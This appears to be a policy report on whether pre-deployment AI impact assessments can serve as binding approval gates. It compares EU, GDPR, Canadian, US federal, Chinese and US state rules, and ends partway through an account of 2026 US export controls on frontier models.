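# Whether Pre-Deployment AI Impact Assessments Can Serve as Binding Approval Gates

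## What an impact assessment is and what makes it a binding gate

An impact assessment is a structured document, completed before a decision, that describes the likely effects of a system or project and the measures planned to limit harm. The practice began with US environmental law at the end of the 1960s and spread to privacy, data protection, human rights and police technology. In the late 2010s, lawyers and researchers began proposing it for artificial intelligence, starting with software that scores job applicants or predicts where crime will happen. Many rules now require an assessment before release, but few make release depend on its findings. An approval gate does, because nobody may release the product until a named decision-maker has found that it meets stated conditions.

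If a product's release depends on an impact assessment, the assessment has to be clear enough to support a yes-or-no decision. An assessment meant to inform debate can be vague in places and still be useful.

### Four kinds of evidence

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants, and employers interview only the people it shortlists. Andrew Selbst points out in *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021) that a computer cannot recognise a good employee, so the designers must choose something measurable for it to predict, such as sales, length of service or performance review scores. Each choice favours different groups, and review scores carry the biases of the managers who gave them.

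An impact assessment of the software would cover matters such as what the software predicts, whose data the company trained it on, who might lose out and what the company will do about it. A decision-maker can use the assessment to learn what the company considered and why. But much of the assessment is forecast, and the company usually writes it.

A model evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. Suppose the company runs the software on applications from 1,000 men and 1,000 women with similar qualifications, and it shortlists 300 of the men and 180 of the women. The women's selection rate is 60% of the men's (95% confidence interval for the ratio: about 0.51 to 0.71), and chance alone would rarely produce a gap that large. This is firmer evidence than a forecast, but it is narrower, because the test cannot show how employers will use the shortlist or whether next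 year's applicants will resemble this sample.

In EU product law, a conformity assessment is a check, done before sale by the maker or an outside body, that a product meets legal requirements. The assessor rules only on whether the product meets each requirement. If the law requires good records and human oversight but sets no limit on gaps between groups, the ranking software can pass with its ratio still at 60%.

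A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A company selling hiring software, for example, would have to claim that the software does not disadvantage women when employers use it to shortlist warehouse staff, break that claim into smaller ones and attach evidence to each. In this example, a decision-maker can then easily find the claim with the weakest evidence. The drawback is that the company writes the argument and wants it to succeed.

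### What turns an assessment into a gate

None of these documents stops a release unless the rules governing it name a decision-maker, state the standard for approval, give the decision-maker the power to refuse, and prohibit release until approval.

The standard is the feature drafters most easily leave vague. Andrew Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017) offers a sample standard for this kind of product, which requires with 95% confidence that the applicants a screening algorithm favours not under-represent any legally protected group by more than 20%. Tutt took the figure from the "four-fifths rule" in US guidelines on employee selection, which, as he cited them, generally treated a selection rate below 80% of the best-placed group's rate as a sign of adverse impact. The ranking software fails because its figure is 60%.

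A clear standard protects the applicant from a decision-maker's whims, but it also fixes in advance what counts as harm. Selbst describes a satirical paper in which Os Keyes, Jevan Hutson and Meredith Durbin apply several audit frameworks to an algorithm that chooses which old people to turn into food, and show it to be fair, accountable and transparent.

The default determines what happens when nobody acts, perhaps because the regulator is short of staff or the file is late. Malgieri and Pasquale (2022), in *From Transparency to Justification*, say that policymakers tend to presume a firm's AI is lawful and investigate only on suspicion. They propose "unlawfulness by default", under which some developers would first have to show that their system meets requirements for security, non-discrimination and accuracy, among others. Selbst discusses a related device called the penalty default, an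 automatic outcome unpleasant enough that firms cooperate to avoid it. It takes effect without a regulator having to choose to punish anyone. A ban on release until approval is about as strong a penalty default as a legislature can write.

### Six steps from disclosure to approval

Rules that use assessments range from a bare duty to publish up to full approval by a regulator.

| Step | Who decides on release | If no outsider acts |
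|---|---|---|
| Publish an assessment | The company | Release |
| File it and proceed | The company | Release |
| Notify and wait | The company, unless the regulator steps in | Release when the waiting period ends |
| Certify oneself | The company, against a legal standard | Release once the company signs |
| Obtain outside certification | An independent certifier | No release |
| Obtain a regulator's approval | A public authority | No release |

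If the company only has a duty to publish, it posts its 60% figure and may start selling the same day. The finding matters only if someone reads it and reacts, such as an employer who buys elsewhere, a journalist, or a group of rejected applicants. The company also has a strong incentive to describe the finding in mild terms.

If a company only has to file the assessment with a regulator, a bad finding does not stop the sale. The filing does create an official record, which can serve as evidence in a lawsuit after the harm has occurred. Selbst argues that US employment discrimination law depends in practice on fault, and that a court cannot judge fault without knowing whether the designers tested other versions, why they rejected them and what the alternatives would have cost. Firms otherwise have no regulatory incentive to record this information.

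Under a notify-and-wait rule, the company files its assessment and then waits a set period, such as 60 days, before selling the software. During that time the regulator can ask questions, and the company may fix the software to avoid a dispute. Whether the assessment's findings can stop the sale depends on the regulator's other powers and on someone reading the filing before the period ends.

Self-certification is the first arrangement under which the finding makes release unlawful. The company must declare that the software meets the four-fifths standard, which it cannot honestly do. But the company is the only party that can withhold the declaration, and it wants to sell the software. It could rerun the test on a more favorable sample or redefine the comparison group, and then sign. Self-certification is formally a gate, but how many releases it prevents depends on later inspections and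 penalties.

An outside certifier would withhold the certificate, and the company would have to retrain the software or try a different certifier. Selbst therefore expects little from private assessors, who are likely to depend on the industry for their income and to need a reputation for being easy to work with to win new business.

At the top of the range is approval regulation. *Certified Safe* (2024), which proposes rules for the most capable general-purpose models, defines this as regulation under which a firm cannot legally market a product, or in some cases even develop it, without a regulator's explicit approval, based on experiments that demonstrate the product's safety. The proposal borrows its procedure from aircraft certification. The regulator lists requirements, the applicant plans experiments to meet each one, and the regulator issues a deployment card only once the results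 meet the requirements. Such a regulator would respond to the 60% ratio by refusing to approve the ranking software or by narrowing its use. Tutt gives the example of a driving algorithm approved only for highways. Similarly, the regulator could approve the ranking software only for occupations in which the tests found no gap.

The AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* warns that oversight modeled on the FDA could produce "check-box certification", draw attention away from existing enforcement powers, and make it easier for industry to capture the regulator.

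### Two kinds of duty and two kinds of error

Lawyers separate procedural duties from substantive ones. A procedural duty requires carrying out an assessment and considering it, whatever the result. A company that carefully documents its 60% ratio, considers it and sells the software anyway has fully complied with this duty. A substantive duty requires refusing or changing the product if the assessment shows unacceptable harm. Publishing, filing and notifying are procedural. Self-certification and the stages after it have a substantive element, because a product can fail them.

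A legislature cannot count on getting a substantive requirement by stating good intentions. Selbst recounts how the US Supreme Court read the environmental statute as essentially procedural despite its forcefully worded goals. He suspects that courts might treat a law on algorithms the same way, so he assumes throughout that algorithmic impact assessments will be procedural. That may be too pessimistic for a well-drafted gate. He says the environmental goals were not specific about outcomes, and courts would find it much harder to treat a numerical limit combined with an express ban on sale as procedural.

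Any gate with a real power to refuse will sometimes approve a system it should stop and sometimes refuse one it should approve. Suppose the company retrains its software and repeats the test, and the shortlist now has 300 men and 255 women. The ratio is 0.85, above the four-fifths line, but with samples of this size the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.74 to 0.98. Under Tutt's wording, the company must show with 95% confidence that the gap is no more than 20%. It cannot, because the interval extends below 0.80, so the software stays off the market. If the rule instead required the regulator to prove a breach, the same software would go on sale. The refusal would be a mistake if the true ratio were 0.85, and the approval would be a mistake if it were 0.76.

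Testing more applicants reduces the conflict between the two rules. With 10,000 applicants in each group and the same ratio, the interval narrows to roughly 0.81 to 0.89, and the software passes under either rule. The company pays for the larger test and waits for its result.

Wrongful refusals are also more likely to be noticed than wrongful approvals. If a regulator wrongly refuses a company's product, the company knows at once and will complain, but a woman left off a shortlist by wrongly approved software will probably never find out why.

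### How the idea reached AI

Tutt, then a lawyer at the US Department of Justice, used drug regulation as the model for a federal agency that could set standards, require disclosure or, at its most aggressive, demand approval before an algorithm reached the market. The agency would approve certain complex and dangerous algorithms once their makers had shown that they were safe and effective for the intended use and that measures against misuse were satisfactory. In a short summary from 2016, he reserved pre-market trials for especially complex algorithms that may pose significant risks to health and safety, such as those in self-driving cars, and his article would leave the vast majority of algorithms untouched.

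In *Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, written for the AI Now Institute, a research group in New York, Reisman, Schultz and colleagues (2018) proposed a process for assessing software that public agencies buy. They drew on environmental, data protection, privacy and human rights assessments. An agency would assess its own systems, arrange access for outside researchers, notify the public before acquiring a system, take comments, and face a formal challenge if the assessment was inadequate or the system harmful. It would renew the assessment regularly, for example every two years. One of their cases was New Orleans, where the data company Palantir had given the police its analytics platform free of charge, which made it less visible to the city council. The mayor's office let the contract lapse after journalists exposed it.

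The proposal by Reisman and colleagues comes closest to notify-and-wait. The agency that wants the system also judges it, and the purchase goes ahead unless somebody successfully challenges it, though Reisman and colleagues did want the public to be able to prevent a harmful system's use. Their footnote on a 2016 law in Santa Clara County, California, describes something closer to a gate. The county's Board of Supervisors must explicitly approve new surveillance technology before it is used, so the law names a decision-maker and prohibits use by default. Reisman and colleagues mention no standard that the board has to apply, so the decision looks more like a political vote than a finding.

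Canada's federal government then put the idea into practice. As Selbst describes it, agencies answer about 60 questions, mostly multiple choice, and their total score determines one of four impact levels, with heavier precautions at higher levels.

### Learning from an assessment and controlling release with it

Selbst's article is the most careful account of what such assessments can achieve inside private companies. He says their goals are to make developers think about harm early, while problems are still easy to fix, and to record what developers decided and why, so that regulators and the public can learn enough to write better rules.

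He expects the early-mitigation goal to fail in many firms. Only the developer has the expertise and information to do the assessment, so it decides what to test and how to describe the result, and profit and fear of liability will influence those decisions. He cites the sociologist Lauren Edelman, who found that firms respond to vague discrimination law with offices, officers and training courses that courts later accept as evidence of compliance, whether or not the workplace has become more equal. The goal of learning is less affected, because it does not require full compliance. A regulator who reads a hundred assessments, thirty of them evasive, still learns a good deal about how companies build hiring software.

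An approval gate cannot tolerate evasion in the same way, because if one of those thirty evasive files decides whether a product is approved, that product is wrongly approved, however candid the other seventy are. Making release depend on the assessment also gives the developer a stronger motive to slant it. Selbst's doubts about early mitigation therefore apply more strongly to an approval gate, unless someone other than the developer can check the evidence.

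The two purposes, learning and approval, favour different questions. Selbst criticises the Canadian form because fixed questions capture only the problems that officials already know about. He would rather ask developers to describe their data, explain their choices and say what effects they expect. These open questions are surely better for learning, but they have no failing answers, which a gate needs in order to block a deployment.

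He takes seriously the case for skipping assessments and going straight to tougher regulation. Facial recognition may be too dangerous for regulators to wait, and reformers may get only one chance at legislation. He replies that rules written without the information from assessments would operate ["partly in the dark"](#). The strength of that reply depends on whether regulators can already say what failure looks like. They had a rough numerical test for hiring software before anyone proposed an algorithmic impact assessment, but they have nothing so simple for general-purpose models. *Certified Safe* lists writing a specific and comprehensive set of requirements among the major obstacles to its own scheme.

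## Which AI rules already make release depend on an assessment

A rule's place on the six steps depends first on whether it bans selling or using the product before someone approves it. A rule without such a ban belongs near the bottom, however long an assessment it requires.

Whether an assessment can block a release also depends largely on the verbs the law uses for the regulator's role. A regulator that approves or authorises can stop a release, and one that gives advice may be able to if it holds other powers. If the regulator doesn't answer an application, some laws treat it as refused and others as granted. A fine for a missing document pushes companies to write documents, while a fine for selling a product that fails the standard gives them a reason to fix the product.

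Under several of the rules below, the company or agency that writes the assessment also decides whether its system is risky enough for the gate to apply, so it can exempt the system before anyone examines the documentation.

The strictest rules are rare. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, used public information to assess how ready 24 countries were to govern the most capable AI. Fewer than 30% had relatively stable arrangements for mitigating risks, limiting what AI systems may do and controlling their deployment.

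### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

The main gate in the EU AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for filtering job applications, according to the European Commission's overview of the law. The maker, which the Act calls the provider, must put such a system through a conformity assessment before selling it. Who carries out the assessment depends on the system's use, according to the Commission's *Article 43* page.

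For seven of the eight listed areas of use, including employment, education and policing, the provider does the assessment itself. It checks its quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and signs a declaration that the system conforms. The ranking software would therefore reach the EU market by self-certification, and its 60% ratio would not automatically keep it out. Providers must have practices to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination, but the Act sets no figure like the four-fifths line and leaves the provider to decide whether it has corrected enough.

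In biometrics, the eighth area, a provider may assess itself only if it has fully applied the Commission's own specifications or harmonised standards, the technical standards that European standards bodies write to spell out the law. Otherwise it must go to a notified body, which is an outside certifier. The standards bodies missed their August 2025 deadline. When a standard is missing, a biometrics company needs outside certification, while a company selling hiring software still assesses itself against the Act's general wording. The biometrics rule is the better design, because the case for requiring a second opinion is strongest when nobody has yet written down what compliance requires.

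The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas without a new act of parliament. Before doing so, it must consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether the notified bodies have enough capacity.

AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, goes through the assessment procedure in the relevant product law, which often involves a notified body. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid using a notified body by applying harmonised standards. When the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer can do this only if it has also applied standards or specifications covering all the AI requirements.

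None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) delayed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to its preamble, this was because standards and national preparations were late. The law firm Morgan Lewis, in *EU Approves Delays and Other Amendments to Certain EU AI Act Obligations* (2026), advised businesses to treat the change mainly as extra time to comply, with the underlying duties largely intact.

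For some products, however, the delay amounts to a permanent exemption. The Act covers high-risk systems already on the market only if their design changes significantly after the start date. A company that launches its ranking software in November 2027 may never have to assess it, while a rival that launches identical software in January 2028 must assess it before the first sale. Systems meant for public authorities are not permanently exempt, but they have until August 2030 to comply.

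A provider can also conclude that its system is not high-risk because it poses no significant risk, even though it is used in a listed area. The provider must document that conclusion and register the system in a public database. Authorities may ask to see the reasoning, but the provider does not need their agreement before selling the system.

The European Union made the AI Office, which is part of the Commission, responsible for pre-sale assessments of certain systems that need outside certification. These include many systems built on a general-purpose model from the same corporate group, and AI built into very large online platforms. The Commission must delegate the testing to notified bodies, which act on its behalf and can lose the work at once if they do it badly. Selbst's worry that certifiers go easy on the firms that hire them applies less when the Commission assigns the work, although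 the provider still pays the notified body directly. The arrangement will probably matter mostly for biometrics, because few other systems under the AI Office need outside certification.

### Rights assessments and police use in the EU

The Act requires a second assessment from the deployer, the organisation using the system. Under the European Commission's *Article 27* text, certain deployers must assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must describe how and how often they will use it, who is likely to be affected, how those people could be harmed, who will oversee the system and what they will do if harm occurs.

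The duty covers public bodies, private companies providing public services, and firms that use AI for credit scoring or for pricing life and health insurance. A public hospital that shortlists nurses with the ranking software would have to write an assessment, but a private retailer hiring warehouse staff with it would not. The hospital then notifies the national market surveillance authority of the results on a standard form. Article 27 sets no waiting period and gives the authority no power to approve or reject the assessment, so the hospital can report a serious risk to women applicants and still start using the software. The penalty is also uncertain, because Article 27 is not on the Act's list of duties that carry its standard fines, and member states mostly set the sanction themselves.

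*Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum and that national authorities may scrutinise deployments more strictly. If that is right, a member state could require approval before its hospitals or welfare offices use a high-risk system. It could not impose a similar requirement on providers, because the Act fully harmonises their duties so that products can move freely between member states.

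The Act makes the same fundamental rights assessment a condition of approval when police use live facial recognition in public places. It bans this use, but member states may allow it for purposes such as finding abducted people or preventing terrorist attacks. A court or independent authority, whose decision is binding, must authorise the use beforehand, and may do so only if the police force has completed the assessment and registered the system. In an emergency, the police can start first and apply within 24 hours, but they must delete the data if the court or authority refuses. The company selling the system does not need this approval.

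Trials of high-risk systems in real-world conditions have a weaker gate. The company must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority for approval, but the European Commission notes that silence for 30 days counts as approval. An authority with too few staff could easily let plans through without reading them. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, reports that by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office would act as their single contact point for market surveillance, although the deadline was August 2025.

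### General-purpose models in the EU

Since August 2025, developers of the most advanced general-purpose models have had a separate duty to evaluate their models and reduce "systemic" risks, such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. Most of the detail is in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which includes a safety chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025). Signing the code is optional, and developers can show compliance in other ways, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025).

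The code makes release depend on an assessment. For each risk, the developer defines measurable tiers of model capability and explains which tiers are acceptable and with what safeguards. It then tests the model, adds a safety margin for errors in the tests, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, add safeguards, and repeat the assessment before proceeding.

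The weakness is that a developer writes its own tiers, so it can set the threshold where its next model will pass. A hiring company would have similar freedom if it could replace the four-fifths rule with a limit of 55%. The code restricts this by requiring the developer to justify its tiers in writing. The AI Office can read the justification, but the developer can release the model without the office's acceptance.

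The timetable confirms that the AI Office has no veto. The developer must finalise its general safety framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office access within five business days. The report on the particular model, with the test results, is due only by the day of release. The developer can submit this report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith and it sends an interim report with its reasons for going ahead. The extension is meant, in the words of Samwald and colleagues, "to facilitate the placing on the market of a model". The AI Office might therefore see the full test results three weeks after the public has started using the model.

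Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had stronger powers, including the power to demand access to a model and its source code, as Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* explains. The European Commission's *Article 93* text also lets it request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of global turnover or €15 million. The Commission can also evaluate models before release, she wrote, but the code does not make developers wait for an evaluation. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market, according to the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

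The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. With a unit of that size, the power to pull a model after launch falls some way short of a routine check on every release.

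### Data protection regulators

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, covers AI systems that process personal data. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before it starts high-risk processing. If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite the planned safeguards, Article 36 requires the organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing begins.

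The authority has eight weeks to respond and can extend this by six, not counting time spent waiting for information. If it thinks the processing would break the law, it gives written advice and can also use its general powers, including a ban. It might advise an employer using the ranking software to retrain it, or order the employer not to process applicants' data with it. The fine for ignoring such an order can be up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, compared with up to €10 million or 2% for failing to consult.

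At this step, the employer must notify the authority and wait, and the authority can refuse. If the authority does not reply in time, the employer may go ahead, although the authority can still intervene later. The same article lets member states require prior authorisation for processing in the public interest, such as social protection or public health. In those cases, the applicant may not go ahead just because the authority has not replied.

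The trigger is weak because the employer writes the assessment and decides how much risk remains. If it concludes that a monthly bias check reduces the risk from high to moderate, it has no duty to consult, and the authority may never hear of the software. An organisation that assesses its system candidly faces a wait of up to 14 weeks and a possible ban, both of which it could avoid by taking a more optimistic view, unless somebody complains.

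### Canada's scoring system

Under Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a federal department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, the scored questionnaire that Selbst describes, and publish the results before it starts using an automated decision system. The department gets risk points if, for example, the system's decisions are hard to reverse, and mitigation points for steps such as consulting outside experts or documenting how it tested its data.

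The tool expresses the risk points as a percentage of the maximum. A score up to 25% puts the system at Level I, up to 50% at Level II, up to 75% at Level III, and anything higher at Level IV. If the department earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the risk score; otherwise it deducts nothing.

Suppose an immigration department plans to sort visa applications by software, and the answers produce a risk score of 56%.

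| Risk score | Share of mitigation points | Final score | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 79% | 56% | III |
| 56% | 80% | 47.6% | II |
| 90% | 80% | 76.5% | IV |

One more percentage point of mitigation moves the visa software from Level III to Level II. Under the directive's 2023 text, the deputy head, the department's most senior civil servant, had to approve a Level III system, and a human had to make the final decision in each case. Neither requirement applied to Level II systems. The 15% deduction can lower a system from Level III to Level II for any risk score between 50% and about 58.8%, because 58.8 × 0.85 is roughly 50.

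Rewarding safeguards is reasonable, but the department answers the questions itself and many of the mitigation points are for procedures, so a system can drop a level without any change in how often it wrongly refuses a visa. The all-or-nothing deduction also gives officials who are just short of 80% a strong reason to look for one more "yes".

Approval by a deputy head is a form of self-certification, because the department that wants the system also approves it. Level IV comes closer to outside approval, because the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, must agree. The directive gives ministers no test that the system must pass, so they can refuse it for any reason or approve it with a poor score. The directive doesn't cover private companies, and a department that breaks it faces internal measures but no fine.

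### US federal agencies

White House memorandum M-25-21, issued by the Office of Management and Budget in April 2025, governs American agencies' own use of AI. It does not cover the government's review of frontier models before their release. Its strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on people's rights or safety.

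Before using a high-impact AI system, an agency must test it in conditions that reflect its expected use. It must also write an impact assessment covering the system's purpose, the quality of the data, possible harms, costs and the findings of a reviewer who did not work on the system. An official then signs to accept the remaining risk. The agency must also monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight and give affected people a way to appeal. Agencies had until April 2026 to make existing systems comply. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must stop it.

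This is stricter than a paperwork rule because an agency cannot lawfully keep using a benefits algorithm that it has never tested. The memorandum sets no maximum error rate, however, and an agency can keep using an algorithm that performed poorly in testing if it plans for the risks and an official accepts them.

The memorandum also lets an agency's chief AI officer waive a requirement for a particular system after finding in writing that compliance would increase risks overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to the Office of Management and Budget, review it every year and publish a summary. The second ground is broad. A large agency could argue that pausing almost any working system would obstruct something critical, and the official who judges the argument works for that agency. Small pilot projects can also get an exemption,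 and the chief AI officer can decide that a use on the memorandum's list of presumed high-impact cases does not qualify as high-impact.

Publication is the main check on these exemptions. Congress, journalists and affected people can follow up on a published waiver, but when a company decides that its hiring software is not high-risk in Europe, the only record is a database entry.

### China's filing regime

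China's Interim Measures for generative AI, which took effect in August 2023, require a security assessment and a "filing" for services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Regulators have applied this to public chatbots in general. A company cannot lawfully open its chatbot to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China has accepted the filing, so the requirement is stricter in practice than the second of the six steps, which the word "filing" suggests. Officials also put their own questions to the model. By the end of March 2025, the administration had accepted 346 services. Research models and tools for internal use do not need to file.

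Unlike most other regimes, this one sets numerical pass marks for general-purpose systems. They appeared in a 2024 technical document, TC260-003, that became the basis for the national standard GB/T 45654-2025. Under the 2024 text, the company draws at least 4,000 items at random from its training data, and human checkers must find at least 96% of them acceptable. It then asks the model at least 1,000 questions, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The company also needs a set of questions that the model should refuse and a set that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

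The last requirement guards against chatbots that avoid unacceptable answers by refusing every question. It is also one of the few requirements in any AI rule that set a numerical limit on excessive caution.

The 90% mark is less strict than it sounds. It applies to the model's score on the sampled questions and leaves no margin for chance, unlike Tutt's proposed rule for screening algorithms. A model that answers acceptably 89% of the time on average would pass a 1,000-question test about one time in six, and a company can run the test privately until it gets a good result. The standard also counts political content, including material that harms the state's image or undermines "core socialist values", as a safety risk alongside discrimination and breaches of privacy. A pass is therefore evidence of compliance with censorship as well as of safety, and it gives little evidence of whether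 the model could help someone carry out a cyberattack.

A provider that launches without filing risks penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws and an order to suspend the service. Of the rules described here, this filing requirement is the clearest example of requiring a regulator's approval before public release. It shows that a government can run this kind of approval gate for hundreds of chatbots, at least when it cares mainly about the content of their answers.

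### Disclosure laws in US states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect in January 2026, requires disclosure but does not stop a developer from releasing a model if its report describes a serious risk. Large developers of frontier models must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks and, when they release a new model, a report that includes a summary of their risk assessments. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, for example when a developer publishes no framework or ignores the one it published.

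That was a deliberate choice. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a guide to implementing the law, says the law aims to produce evidence about AI risks for future policy. The law trusts companies to design their own safeguards and gives public bodies the means to check their claims. Producing evidence for policy is Selbst's learning goal applied to frontier models, and the law could achieve it without ever blocking a release. The guide also expects many governments to want confidence that a model has had appropriate safety testing before they allow its deployment, which would require a different kind of law.

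New York came close to prohibiting large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act included this prohibition when the legislature passed it in June 2025, and defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The duty was substantive, but the developer would have judged its own risk, and the attorney general could have challenged that judgement only afterwards, in court.

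Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after the legislature agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments replaced the ban on unsafe release with duties to publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours. They also cut the maximum fines from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. The objection to the original wording had some merit, because "unreasonable risk" gives a developer little idea of which test result should stop a launch. But the legislature could have defined the standard more closely instead of removing the prohibition.

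As passed in 2024, Colorado's AI Act required organisations that used high-risk AI systems for decisions such as hiring and lending to complete an impact assessment every year and keep it on file. The attorney general could request the assessment but did not approve it. An organisation that complied was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care to prevent discrimination, so the assessment served more as a legal defence than as a condition of use. In 2025 lawmakers postponed the Act's start from February to June 2026. New York City's hiring audit law, which few employers appear to follow, requires a published bias audit but sets no pass mark.

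### The main rules compared

| Rule and step | Who assesses | Who can refuse | What happens by default | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk systems, most uses (from December 2027): certify oneself | Provider | Provider; authorities can act after sale | No sale until the provider signs | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
| EU biometrics without full use of standards (from December 2027): outside certification | Notified body | Notified body | No sale | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
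| EU fundamental rights assessment (from December 2027): file and proceed | Deployer | Deployer | Use goes ahead | Mostly left to member states |
| EU code for general-purpose models: certify oneself and file | Developer | Developer; the Commission can seek withdrawal | Release once the developer accepts the risk | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover, under the Act |
| GDPR Article 36: notify and wait | Organisation processing the data | Data protection authority | Processing can start after 8 to 14 weeks | Up to €10 million or 2% of turnover; double for defying a ban |
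| Canada, Level III: certify oneself | Department | Its deputy head | No operation | Internal measures |
| Canada, Level IV: approval by ministers | Department | Treasury Board | No operation | Internal measures |
| US memorandum M-25-21: certify oneself | Agency | Agency officials | No use without compliance or a waiver | No fine; the agency must stop the use |
| China, public generative AI: regulator's approval | Provider, with official tests | Cyberspace Administration | No public launch | Suspension and other legal penalties |
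| California SB 53: publish | Developer | Developer | Release | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended: publish | Developer | Developer | Release | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |

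## How the US government held back AI models in 2026

No federal statute requires an American company to get approval before releasing an AI model. California and New York require developers to publish their safety plans, and memorandum M-25-21 covers only the government's own systems. Yet in June 2026 the Commerce Department caused one leading developer to withdraw two models, and two weeks later another cut back a launch at the government's request. Both events followed an executive order that described federal review as voluntary.

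### The draft order of May

In April 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, announced that its new model, Mythos, had exceptional hacking abilities. A model that finds unknown flaws in software helps defenders patch them and attackers exploit them, so it matters who gets it first. The White House drafted an executive order to give the government and selected companies a head start.

Federal testing before release already existed on a small scale. The Commerce Department had signed agreements with frontier developers for tests by its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave the government access to major new models before and after release, but did not cover other frontier developers or provide for public reporting of the tests, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

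*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) described the new order based on a leaked draft. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its model counted as a "covered frontier model". It could then give officials and "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure, access to the model during a 90-day window before public release, so that they could find and patch weaknesses. The drafters expected people to call this a hidden licensing requirement, and they wrote a denial into the text.

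The White House invited the heads of five AI companies to a signing on 21 May but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. President Trump said he disliked parts of the order and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. David Sacks, his former adviser on AI, had called him that morning and reportedly raised a concern, shared by some in the industry, that a voluntary review could become a de facto licensing regime.

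Frazier and Rozenshtein still thought the order was worth having. They conceded that 90 days is a drawback in a race, that CAISI might not cope with the queue (one critic had counted six model releases in three months), and that officials who help choose trusted partners can favour some firms over others. But without the order, they argued, the government would keep getting access through case-by-case private arrangements and would improvise after a serious scare. The Commerce Department did so 17 days after they published. Sacks was right that compulsion was coming, but it came through a power the government already had, which cancelling the order did not remove.

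### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June. The signed version, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a benchmark and a framework.

The benchmark is a classified process for measuring a model's skill at cyber operations. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, uses it to decide which models count as covered frontier models. Under the framework, a developer may ask for that decision, work with officials to choose the trusted partners, and give the government access for up to 30 days before giving those partners the model. The wait before a public launch could be longer, so the 30 days are not directly comparable with the 90 days in the draft.

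The benchmark determines which models are reviewed, but the order sets no standard that a model must meet to pass, comparable to the four-fifths line for hiring software or the 90% mark for Chinese chatbots. If officials examine a model for 30 days and find that it can hack into power stations, the order gives them no power to stop its release, so they can only try to persuade the developer. The benchmark also measures only cyber capabilities, so the order would not cover a model that is mediocre at hacking but very helpful to someone making a biological weapon.

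Under section 3(c) of the order, nothing in section 3 may be taken to authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This prevents officials from treating section 3 as a source of licensing power, but it does not limit powers that Congress has granted them elsewhere, including export control. A company also could not sue to keep the review voluntary, because under section 5 the order creates no enforceable rights.

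On paper, developers can ignore the scheme entirely, so it requires less of them than any of the six steps from disclosure to approval. In July, the Congressional Research Service identified the likely gaps: major developers might decline to take part, the definition of a covered model might be too narrow, and the review might be too short to find the risks. The order also provided no new money.

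### The export-control letter to Anthropic

On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter imposing export controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models for everyone.

The department used what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter. Most export controls appear in published rules, which list the goods and destinations that need a licence. The rules also let the department notify a single company that it needs a licence for a particular item. The department does not consult the public first, and the requirement takes effect when the company receives the notice. The department used such letters in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling its best AI chips to China, weeks before it published a general rule.

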